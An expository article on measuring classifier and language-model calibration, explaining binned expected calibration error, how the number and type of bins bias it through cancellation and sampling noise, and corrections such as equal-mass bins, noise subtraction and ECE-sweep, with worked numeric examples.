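# Measuring Calibration With and Without Bins: How Binning Changes Expected Calibration Error, and Whether Cumulative Measures Can Replace It

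## What calibration is and how binned error is computed

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Suppose a language model gives a hundred answers, each with 80 percent confidence. If about 80 are right, the model is calibrated at that level of confidence, and if only 60 are right, it is overconfident. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers with similar confidence into bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right.

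*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the reliability diagram, the standard plot of calibration, to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). It spread after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to show that the neural networks of the time were badly overconfident.

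Any calibration measure needs two numbers for each answer. The score, also called confidence, is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to the answer. The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet they found no calibration figure in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

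Calibration is separate from accuracy and usefulness. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that assigns every photograph a 50 percent chance of being a dog, in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish the dogs from the cats. Researchers therefore tend to report calibration alongside other measures, such as accuracy or the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, and it also penalises a model for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

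### The true calibration error

S denotes the score and Y the outcome. The true frequency of success at a given score is the share of right answers among all the answers the model would give with that score, over the whole population of questions and not only the ones on the test. The calibration gap at that score is the true frequency minus the score. If the model is right 70 percent of the time when its score is 0.9, the gap is −0.2.

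The true calibration error, a term from Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, averages the size of this gap over all the scores that the model produces. In its absolute form it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(Y=1 \mid S) - S|\,\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the model's own distribution of scores, so that a gap at a score the model often gives counts for more than a gap at a rare one. The squared form averages the squared gap instead, and authors usually take the square root at the end to get back to the scale of probabilities:

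$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(P(Y=1 \mid S) - S)^2\big]}$$

This second quantity is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The two forms can rank models differently. Suppose one model is off by 0.1 at every score, and another is perfectly calibrated on half of its answers and off by 0.2 on the other half. Both have an absolute error of 0.1, but the first has an RMS error of 0.1 and the second about 0.14, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Roelofs and colleagues prefer the squared form because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm. The absolute form is easier to read because it is the average distance between the probability the model gave and the one it should have given.

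Neither quantity can be computed directly from a test set, because an evaluator sees only one outcome for each answer, 0 or 1, and never the true frequency at a score. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates the difficulty with two answers that both have a score of 0.7, one right and one wrong. When each score is compared with its own outcome, the right answer looks like an error of 0.3 and the wrong one like an error of 0.7. If each outcome stood in for the true frequency, a perfectly calibrated model that always gave 0.7 would therefore look wrong by 0.42 on average.

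A score that can take any value between 0 and 1 may never come up twice, so an evaluator may be unable to collect many answers with the same score and take the share that were right. Guo and colleagues note that no finite sample is then enough to determine the frequency of correct answers at each exact score. The evaluator has to use answers with nearby scores, and must assume that the true frequency does not change sharply between them. Kumar and colleagues add that the data cannot confirm this assumption. Every method of estimating the true calibration error has to combine information from nearby scores in some way, and binning is the simplest.

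### Where scores come from

The last layer of an ordinary neural network classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the score.

With more than two classes, calibration is usually measured on the top answer alone, which ignores the other probabilities. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50 percent chance of a benign tumour, a 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40 percent chance of something from a long list of other conditions. The doctor would like all of these numbers to be trustworthy, perhaps the 10 percent most of all, but the usual practice only compares the 50 percent with whether the tumour was benign. Lane lists stricter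 definitions, which require each class's probability, or the whole set of probabilities at once, to be correct, but describes the top-answer version as the most common. One advantage of that version is that it reduces a problem with any number of classes to pairs of one score and one outcome.

Language models offer more ways to compute a confidence score. They write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assign each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so five tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.59. Some researchers therefore adjust for length, and here taking the fifth root brings the score back to 0.9. Even on multiple-choice questions, researchers have to decide which tokens count as the answer, and the decision changes the score. Outsiders cannot see these probabilities for many commercial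 models.

An evaluator without access to the model's probabilities can ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to group differently worded answers by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the score. Agreement is evidence of correctness, but not proof, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If the same samples are used both to pick the most common answer and to measure its share, the share is too high on average, because an answer that is overrepresented by chance is more likely to be picked. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. The resulting score is biased downward instead, because the first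 batch sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most frequent one overall.

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Confidence that the model states in its reply is called verbalized confidence. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) told models to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects. OpenAI's o1 got 8 percent of the questions right with an average confidence of 93 percent. The newer o3 got about 20 percent right with an average confidence of 55 percent.

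Such figures depend on the wording of the request. Han and colleagues added an instruction to explain the confidence figure, and o3's calibration error on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, fell from 24 to 9 percent while its accuracy hardly changed. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) documents that models also tend to state a few round numbers, which affects any method that relies on sorting scores.

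A calibration error therefore always depends on both the model and the method used to get confidence scores from it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. They ask evaluators to state which of the two they tested.

### The binned estimate

Once every answer has a score and an outcome, the calculation of binned ECE is short. The evaluator

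1. cuts the range from 0 to 1 into bins and puts each answer in the bin that contains its score;
2. works out, for each bin, the average outcome, which is the share of right answers (its accuracy);
3. works out the average score in the same bin;
4. takes the absolute difference between the two;
5. multiplies each difference by the share of all answers that fall in that bin, and adds up the results.

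For n answers in B bins, with n<sub>b</sub> answers in bin b, the formula is

$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\big|$$

Empty bins contribute nothing. The squared version squares each bin's difference before weighting it and takes the square root of the sum. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports this root-mean-square calibration error. The entry with the highest accuracy, 54.8 percent, has a calibration error of 39 percent, and the runner-up, with 46.5 percent accuracy, has a calibration error of 20 percent.

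The name "expected calibration error" causes some confusion because it is used for both a population expectation and the binned estimate computed from a sample. Roelofs and colleagues suggest reading the E as "estimated" for the binned figure. Papers often define ECE as the population average and then measure it with bins, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does.

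Two kinds of bins are common, equal-width and equal-mass. Equal-width bins each cover the same share of the score range. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten of them, the first from 0 to 0.1, the second from just above 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to 1. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrow where scores are crowded and wide where scores are sparse. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on training image classifiers, sorts the predictions by confidence and divides them into bins of 100.

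Equal-width bins are more common. In 2022, Roelofs and colleagues described 15 equal-width bins as the most popular setting, and 15 is still the default in TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error*, a standard software tool. Recent papers on language models often use ten. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten and also reports an equal-mass figure to check that its results do not depend on the binning.

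### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions, with these scores and outcomes.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the ten answers are right, and the average score is 0.755. With ten equal-width bins, the five bins up to 0.5 are empty, and each of the other five holds two answers, a fifth of the total.

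| Bin | Scores | Outcomes | Average score | Accuracy | Difference | Times 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.52, 0.58 | 1, 0 | 0.550 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.63, 0.69 | 1, 0 | 0.660 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.74, 0.78 | 1, 1 | 0.760 | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.83, 0.88 | 0, 1 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.93, 0.97 | 1, 1 | 0.950 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

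The last column adds up to 0.171, which is the binned ECE. On average, accuracy and confidence within a bin differ by about 17 percentage points. The root-mean-square version on the same bins is higher, at 0.207, because the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a large difference. Five equal-mass bins would group the answers into the same pairs and also give 0.171, but other numbers of bins give other values.

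In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the two outcomes differ from their scores by +0.48 and −0.58. Either difference alone is weak evidence about the model's calibration. Pooling averages them to −0.05. In a large sample, this averaging cancels out the luck of individual answers and leaves the calibration gap. With two answers per bin, much of that luck remains. For example, if the answer with a score of 0.83 had been right, the binned ECE would have been 0.129.

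### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each occupied bin as one point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For the ten answers, the points are (0.55, 0.5), (0.66, 0.5), (0.76, 1), (0.855, 0.5) and (0.95, 1), with three below the diagonal and two above. The vertical distance from each point to the diagonal is that bin's difference in the table.

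Many papers draw bars instead of points, and some place each marker at the middle of its bin. Lane advises against using the middle, because scores may bunch at one end of the bin, leaving the marker in the wrong place. The plain diagram also omits the number of answers in each bin, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a reader cannot compute the binned ECE from it or tell whether a large departure from the diagonal rests on only a few answers.

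Error bars partly help with this. Han and colleagues draw them at 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy in a bin and n is the number of answers in it. For a bin with one right answer out of two, this gives plus or minus 0.69, which covers every possible accuracy. For a bin with two right out of two, it gives zero, which is clearly too narrow. The formula is an approximation meant for bins with many answers, and Han and colleagues left bins with fewer than 30 answers out of one of their plots.

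The definition of true calibration error doesn't involve bins, which are only one way to estimate a frequency that nobody can observe. Lane's review counts 82 major measures of calibration, including families of measures that smooth the outcomes with a kernel or a fitted curve, or keep a running total of the differences between outcome and score along the sorted answers. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate the absolute error by testing how much a learned correction of the scores improves predictions on held-out answers. Other researchers would keep the bins and correct the estimate. Researchers disagree about whether a measure without bins can replace binned ECE, and whether it would still measure the same thing.

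## How the choice of bins changes the reported error

The ten answers in the worked example have a binned ECE of 0.055 with 2 equal-width bins, 0.087 with 5, 0.171 with 10, and 0.365 with 20. The estimate varies because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel in wide bins, which makes it too low, while narrow bins hold too few answers to average out luck, which makes it too high.

### Splitting a bin never lowers the estimate

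Binned ECE multiplies each bin's average difference by the bin's share of the answers, so the number of answers in the bin cancels out. This leaves a simpler formula, which Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use:

$$\text{binned ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\Big|\sum_{i \in b}(Y_i - S_i)\Big|$$

A bin's total T is the sum of outcome minus score over its answers, and the bin contributes |T|/n to the binned ECE, where n is the number of answers across all bins. Splitting a bin into two parts with totals T₁ and T₂ changes its contribution from |T₁ + T₂|/n to (|T₁| + |T₂|)/n. By the triangle inequality, the split cannot lower the binned ECE. It leaves the value unchanged if T₁ and T₂ have the same sign, and raises it by 2 min(|T₁|, |T₂|)/n if they have opposite signs.

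In the worked example, the five occupied bins of width 0.1 have totals of −0.10, −0.32, +0.48, −0.71 and +0.10. Their absolute values add up to 1.71, and dividing by the ten answers gives a binned ECE of 0.171. Using five equal-width bins instead merges the second occupied bin with the third and the fourth with the fifth. The totals become −0.10, +0.16 and −0.61, and the binned ECE falls to 0.087. With two bins, all ten answers fall in the upper one, the total is −0.55, and the binned ECE is 0.055.

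The same argument, applied repeatedly, covers any finer set of bins that keeps all the old edges. It also shows that the error is lowest when all the answers share one bin, which compares overall accuracy with the average score, and highest when each answer has its own bin. For the ten answers these limits are 0.055 and 0.365, so the four results above span the whole range.

More bins can still give a lower value if the edges move. Three equal-width bins give 0.109 on the ten answers, more than five bins give, because the edge at 0.667 separates answers that the five bins pool. Splitting a bin never lowers the squared error either, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

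### What wide bins hide

With unlimited data there is no sampling noise, and only cancellation is left. Let r(S) be the calibration gap at score S, and let 1(S ∈ b) equal 1 when the score lies in bin b and 0 otherwise. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\sum_b \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(S)\,\mathbf{1}(S\in b)\big]\Big| \;\le\; \sum_b \mathbb{E}\big[\,|r(S)|\,\mathbf{1}(S\in b)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,|r(S)|$$

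The left side is the binned error in the whole population, and the right side is the true calibration error. The binned error therefore never exceeds the true error, however the bins are chosen. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for the squared error.

Changing the number of bins can greatly change the binned ECE. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) construct a model that gives a score of 0.52 to 450 answers, all wrong, and a score of 0.58 to 550 answers, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the same bin, where the average score is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the binned ECE is 0.003. With fifteen, a bin edge at 0.533 separates the two groups, and the binned ECE rises to 0.465.

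Kumar and colleagues prove that for any bins chosen in advance, some pattern of outcomes has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) study a calibration gap that switches between +c and −c many times across the score range. If the gap goes through m cycles, K bins capture at most K/m of the true squared error, so ten bins capture at most a tenth of it when there are 100 cycles.

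Real models probably don't behave like this very often. Chatterjee and Barber note that standard classifiers usually have smooth or steadily rising curves of accuracy against score. For such models the gap changes sign only a few times, and cancellation mostly affects the bins where the sign changes.

Cancellation between different kinds of question is more common. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, test Laya, a model that picks one of several options its user supplies. Its binned ECE is 0.073 on 1,065 synthetic questions, but when they split the questions into four groups by type and number of options, the average error of the groups is 0.143. Laya is overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five.

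Part of the jump from 0.073 to 0.143 comes from counting a group of 25 questions as heavily as one of 681. Weighting each group by its size gives an average of about 0.107. That average must be at least 0.073, because splitting every bin by group also makes the bins finer. Narrower score bins would not reveal all of the hidden error, because questions from two groups can have exactly the same score, and even the true calibration error averages over those questions.

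### What narrow bins add

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a binned ECE above zero on a finite sample, because chance makes each bin's accuracy differ from its average score and the absolute value counts every difference as error. The noise floor is the binned ECE expected from such a model.

For n answers in M equal-mass bins, the floor follows in three steps.

1. If the model is calibrated, outcome minus score averages zero for each answer, with variance S(1 − S). This variance is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99.
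2. A bin holds n/M answers. Its average difference therefore has a standard deviation of about the square root of Mv/n, where v is the mean of S(1 − S).
3. With enough answers in the bin, this difference roughly follows a normal distribution. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.

All the bins have equal weight, so their average is

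$$\text{noise floor} \approx 0.80\sqrt{\frac{Mv}{n}}$$

The formula comes out slightly too high when S(1 − S) differs a lot between bins. Doubling the number of bins raises the floor by about 41 percent, and halving the floor takes four times as many answers. With v at 0.15, which corresponds to scores around 0.82, the floors are:

| Answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.138 |
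| 500 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.062 |
| 2,500 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

A reported error of 0.05 on 500 questions with ten bins is therefore hardly different from perfect calibration.

With only ten answers, we can calculate the floor exactly by averaging over every possible set of outcomes for a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores.

| Equal-width bins | Binned ECE of the ten answers | Noise floor |
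|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.229 |
| 20 | 0.365 | 0.329 |

The model's error is lower than a perfectly calibrated model's average error with 2, 5 or 10 bins, and only slightly higher with 20. The ten answers are therefore no evidence of miscalibration, despite an error of 17 percentage points. The approximate formula works well even here, giving 0.23 for five occupied bins and v = 0.165.

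The floor depends on the scores as well as the number of answers. Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated versions of their groups and recorded the error that only 5 percent of the simulations exceeded. This was 0.195 for the group of 25 questions and 0.052 for the group of 681. It was lower still, 0.036, for a group of 270, because that group's average score was 0.947 and S(1 − S) is small when S is near 1. The group of 25 had a measured error of 0.154, which chance alone could have produced.

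The squared error has a simpler floor, which needs no normal approximation. A bin with n<sub>b</sub> answers has weight n<sub>b</sub>/n, and its average difference has variance v<sub>b</sub>/n<sub>b</sub>, where v<sub>b</sub> is the mean of S(1 − S) in the bin. The product is v<sub>b</sub>/n, and adding over M equal-mass bins gives Mv/n. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and K equal-width bins, Chatterjee and Barber derive the exact value

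$$\frac{K}{6n}\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^{n}\right)$$

The 6 comes from the mean of S(1 − S), which is then 1/6, and the expression in large brackets is the chance that a given bin isn't empty. Unless there are very few answers, the whole formula is close to K/(6n). With 1,000 answers and 15 bins, it is 0.0025, and its square root is about 0.05.

In the squared error, a nearly empty bin adds as much noise as a full one, because the bin's count, n<sub>b</sub>, cancels out. If 990 answers have scores near 0.98, ten have scores near 0.55, and equal-width bins separate the two groups, the ten answers contribute more than twelve times as much noise as the 990. Splitting the same answers into two equal-mass bins would reduce the total noise to about a sixth. In the absolute error, a bin's noise grows with the square root of its count, so sparse bins contribute less of the noise.

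Noise also complicates the evidence that binning hides error. Kumar and colleagues measured the RMS error of a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins, and they concluded that earlier papers had reported errors that were too low. Using more bins reveals errors that cancel out within wider bins, but it also adds noise to an uncorrected estimate. With 100 bins and 25,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured RMS error of up to about 0.03 from noise alone.

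### Finding a number of bins that balances the two

Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with a known true calibration error to find out which error dominates in practice. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image collections, and fitted one smooth curve to each classifier's distribution of scores and another to its accuracy at each score. From each pair of curves they could calculate the true calibration error and draw any number of artificial test sets. They drew 1,000 test sets at each sample size and compared the average estimate with the true value, using the RMS error.

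The binned estimate could be too high or too low. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins. Most of the classifiers trained on the two smaller collections gave scores close to 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and left a few in sparse lower bins, where noise adds the most to the squared error.

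The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 answers, the estimate for such a model could still be 2 percentage points too high. With 200 answers and equal-width bins, an estimate of 12 percent could come from a true error of either 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the scores were distributed. The variance of the estimates hardly depended on the number of bins, so an evaluator who repeats the test with new questions may get nearly the same wrong figure each time.

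Roelofs and colleagues also measured how often a test based on binned error detects miscalibration. Detecting a true error of 2 percent took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, the test reliably detected only true errors above 10 percent. Their corrected estimator did better but had similar limits.

Theory gives a rough guide to how the number of bins should grow with the number of answers, n. Hanada and Futami show that if the calibration gap doesn't change abruptly with the score, the total error of M equal-width bins is at most of the order of 1/M + √(M/n). The first term accounts for cancellation and the second for noise. The two terms balance when M is proportional to the cube root of n. If the constant of proportionality were 1, that would mean about 10 bins for 1,000 answers and 100 for a million. The right constant may not be 1, because it depends on how quickly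 the unknown gap changes with the score.

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) shows how much the number of bins can matter for models that predict a whole distribution for a continuous quantity. The test checks whether outcomes fall evenly across the predicted percentiles. Kipnis simulates 5,000 outcomes from a model whose error goes through 50 cycles. Using 17 bins, about the cube root of 5,000, would average away nearly all of this error. By Kipnis's formula, an evaluator could use up to 303 bins and still keep the chances of a false alarm and a miss to a combined 10 percent.

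Chatterjee and Barber compared four rules for choosing the number of bins on simulated data and on four sentiment classifiers applied to Amazon reviews. Always using ten bins worked for two of the classifiers but not reliably for the other two, and it missed much of the error when the simulated gap oscillated quickly. Using n/20 bins, where n is the sample size, gave estimates that stayed too high however large the sample was, because each bin always held 20 answers and so the noise never shrank. Setting the number of bins to the square root or cube root of n worked with enough data, but rapidly changing gaps required large samples.

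### The same classifier on 1,300 images and on 1.28 million

In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) tested how sample size affects the binned error's sensitivity to the number of bins. They ran one standard image classifier on ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, which fall into 1,000 classes of about 1,300 images each. For five of the classes, they computed the binned error with various numbers of equal-width and equal-mass bins. In every class the error varied enormously, even with modest changes in the number of bins. On the full set it was fairly stable from 8 bins to 1,024. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues favour a different kind of measure, but they accept that binned error could be a decent metric for the full set.

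The noise floor accounts for much of the contrast. With v at 0.15, the floor for 1,300 answers rises from about 0.024 with 8 bins to 0.049 with 32, while for the full set it stays below 0.012 even with 1,024 bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also weight each bin by its width instead of its share of the answers. This gives sparse parts of the score range more weight than in the usual binned ECE, which probably makes the swings larger.

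A large sample doesn't always make the reported error reliable. In a simulation with 32,768 answers, where the true accuracy varied on a fine scale, the error still changed widely with the number of bins. In another simulation, each bin held 16 answers even as the sample grew, and perfectly calibrated and miscalibrated models had similar errors at every sample size.

Changing the bins changes the reliability diagram as well as the reported error. For the ten answers, two equal-width bins give a single point at (0.755, 0.7), slightly below the diagonal. Five bins give (0.55, 0.5), (0.71, 0.75) and (0.90, 0.75), so the model looks about right at the first two points and overconfident at the third. Ten bins give a zigzag that crosses the diagonal twice on the way up and once on the way down. With twenty bins, every point is at the top or bottom edge of the plot because each occupied bin holds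 one answer.

Larger samples have a milder version of the same problem. If 1,300 images fall into 8 equal-mass bins, a bin with 80 percent accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 32 bins the margin is about 12 percentage points, so neighbouring bins can easily differ by chance, and someone who sees only that diagram may try to explain bumps that are noise. Relying only on the 8-bin diagram may mean missing a real bump.

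### When the bins change a ranking

Evaluators often care more about which model has the lower error than about the exact error. Nixon and colleagues tested whether the choice of bins changes this comparison. They applied eight recalibration methods, which adjust a model's scores to match observed frequencies, to one image classifier, and ranked the results under 32 versions of calibration error. Two of these versions differ only in that one uses equal-width bins and the other uses equal-mass bins. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, ranked first with equal-width bins and fifth with equal-mass bins.

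Changing the number of bins from 10 to 50 in steps of ten also changed how the models ranked. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the average agreement was 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins are the better choice on this evidence, but an average of 0.59 still allows many changes in rank.

Changes in the reported error affect decisions, such as which recalibration method to use. For each of ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used binned ECE to choose among three recalibration methods. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three of the classifiers.

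Noise alone can reverse the ranking of two models that spread their scores differently. Suppose two models each give 400 answers. Model A is perfectly calibrated, with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. Model B always gives scores close to 0.95 and is right 90 percent of the time. With five equal-mass bins, the expected binned ECE is about 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, which is the right order. With twenty bins, it is about 0.08 for A and 0.06 for B. Model A now looks worse because its scores are closer to 0.5, where outcomes are noisier.

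The choice of bins doesn't change the ranking of models when their calibration errors differ by much more than the noise and each model is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. If every bin is overconfident, the gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign, so the binned ECE equals the average confidence minus the accuracy, whatever the bins. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 has an average confidence of 93 percent and an accuracy of 8 percent, so its ECE is 0.85 for any bins that are all overconfident. The choice of bins matters most when comparing models that are already well calibrated.

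Khan and Misri found that the order stayed the same under five binning rules. They measured the error of Laya's original scores and two recalibrated versions, averaging it over the four groups of questions. One version uses a separate temperature for each group, and the other uses isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function.

| Bins | Original scores | Isotonic regression | Temperature per group |
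|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The error of the original scores ranges from 0.133 to 0.156, and the order of the three is the same in every row. The error must rise from 5 to 10 to 20 equal-width bins because each set keeps all the edges of the one before. The size of the improvement varies with the choice of bins. Temperatures cut the error by 51 percent with five equal-width bins but by only 35 percent with ten equal-mass bins, because noise makes up a larger share of a small error than of a large one.

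Even the order of the corrections in the table is uncertain. Khan and Misri fitted each correction on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this for ten random splits. With ten equal-width bins, the average error was 0.074 for isotonic regression and 0.078 for temperatures, the reverse of the order in the table. Both were still far below the original 0.143.

### Defaults in software and benchmarks

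Two teams that keep the default bins in common tools can report different errors for the same answers, because the defaults differ. TorchMetrics defaults to 15 equal-width bins, while the calibration curve function in the Python library scikit-learn, used for reliability diagrams, defaults to five. Khan and Misri use ten equal-width bins in their published code. For 500 answers with v at 0.15, moving from 5 to 15 equal-mass bins would raise the noise floor from 0.031 to 0.054.

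The public scoring script for Humanity's Last Exam fixes the size of the bins instead of their number. It sorts the answers by stated confidence, cuts them into bins of about 100, as *AugMix* did, and computes the RMS error. This can put answers with the same stated confidence into different bins. Fixing the bin size also makes the noise easy to bound. With 100 answers in each bin, the squared floor is v/100, and v is never more than 0.25, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an RMS error of at most about 5 percent. The errors of 39 and 20 percent for the two most accurate models on the leaderboard are far too large to be noise. An evaluator would need to correct for the floor before concluding that a model with a reported error of 6 percent is miscalibrated.

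## The case for keeping bins and correcting them

Sampling noise makes binned ECE too high, and cancellation inside wide bins makes it too low. Researchers who want to keep the measure argue that reducing these errors is easier than replacing it. Its units are easy to understand, since an error of 0.05 means accuracy and confidence differ by 5 percentage points on average. The bins also show which confidence scores are miscalibrated, for instance only those above 0.9. Researchers have published binned errors for many models since 2017, so readers can compare new results with earlier ones.

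Comparing results with earlier papers needs some care, because those papers used different bins and because subtracting noise lowers the error relative to an older, uncorrected figure. An evaluator who corrects the estimate should therefore report the standard figure as well.

### Equal-mass bins

The simplest correction is to replace equal-width bins with equal-mass ones, so that no bin is nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues recommend this for every estimator that uses bins.

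If forty answers all have a score of 0.9 and a bin edge falls among them, their order in the file decides which bin each one joins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) identifies such ties as the typical reason why equal-mass bins still give unstable results.

### Subtracting the noise

Noise inflates the squared error by an amount the evaluator can estimate and subtract. Kumar and colleagues took this correction from meteorology, where two groups had published it in 2012. Bin b contains n<sub>b</sub> answers, with an average score s<sub>b</sub> and an accuracy a<sub>b</sub>.

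1. If the true accuracy in the bin is p, the measured accuracy varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n<sub>b</sub>.
2. The squared difference between accuracy and score is therefore too high by p(1 − p)/n<sub>b</sub> on average.
3. Nobody knows p, but a<sub>b</sub>(1 − a<sub>b</sub>)/(n<sub>b</sub> − 1) has exactly this average value, so the evaluator subtracts it.

The corrected squared error is

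$$\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(a_b - s_b)^2 - \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin holds 100 answers with an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.85. The squared difference is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0013, which leaves 0.0012. After taking square roots, the bin's error falls from 5 percentage points to about 3.5. The correction requires at least two answers in every bin, and it is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same score and approximate otherwise.

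Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction also reduces the number of answers an evaluator needs. To estimate the squared calibration error of a model with B possible scores to within 50 percent, the uncorrected estimate needs a sample that grows in proportion to B, apart from logarithmic factors, while the corrected estimate needs one that grows with the square root of B. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore takes about four times as many answers without the correction and about twice as many with it. The difference arises because each bin adds a small upward bias to the uncorrected estimate and these biases accumulate, whereas the errors left after correction are random and partly cancel across bins. The proof requires each bin to hold at least half as many answers as it would if they were divided equally, which is another reason to use equal-mass bins.

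With two equal-mass bins, the ten answers from the worked example have a squared error of 0.0036. Subtracting the correction of 0.05 gives −0.046. A true squared error cannot be negative, so this only means that noise could account for all of the measured error. An evaluator who wants a root-mean-square figure has to replace the negative value with zero, and doing so for many models brings back some of the upward bias.

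The usual absolute error has no equally simple correction, because the effect of noise on it depends on the unknown true gap. If a bin's true gap is zero, a chance difference in either direction counts as error. If the gap is much larger than the noise, noise raises the measured difference about as often as it lowers it, and the bias almost disappears. Kumar and colleagues offer an approximate correction that worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it. Neither correction recovers errors that cancel inside a bin.

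### ECE-sweep

Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins from the data. Their method, ECE-sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until some bin has a lower accuracy than the bin before it. It then uses the previous number of bins. Accuracy should rise with confidence, so a dip suggests that the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate.

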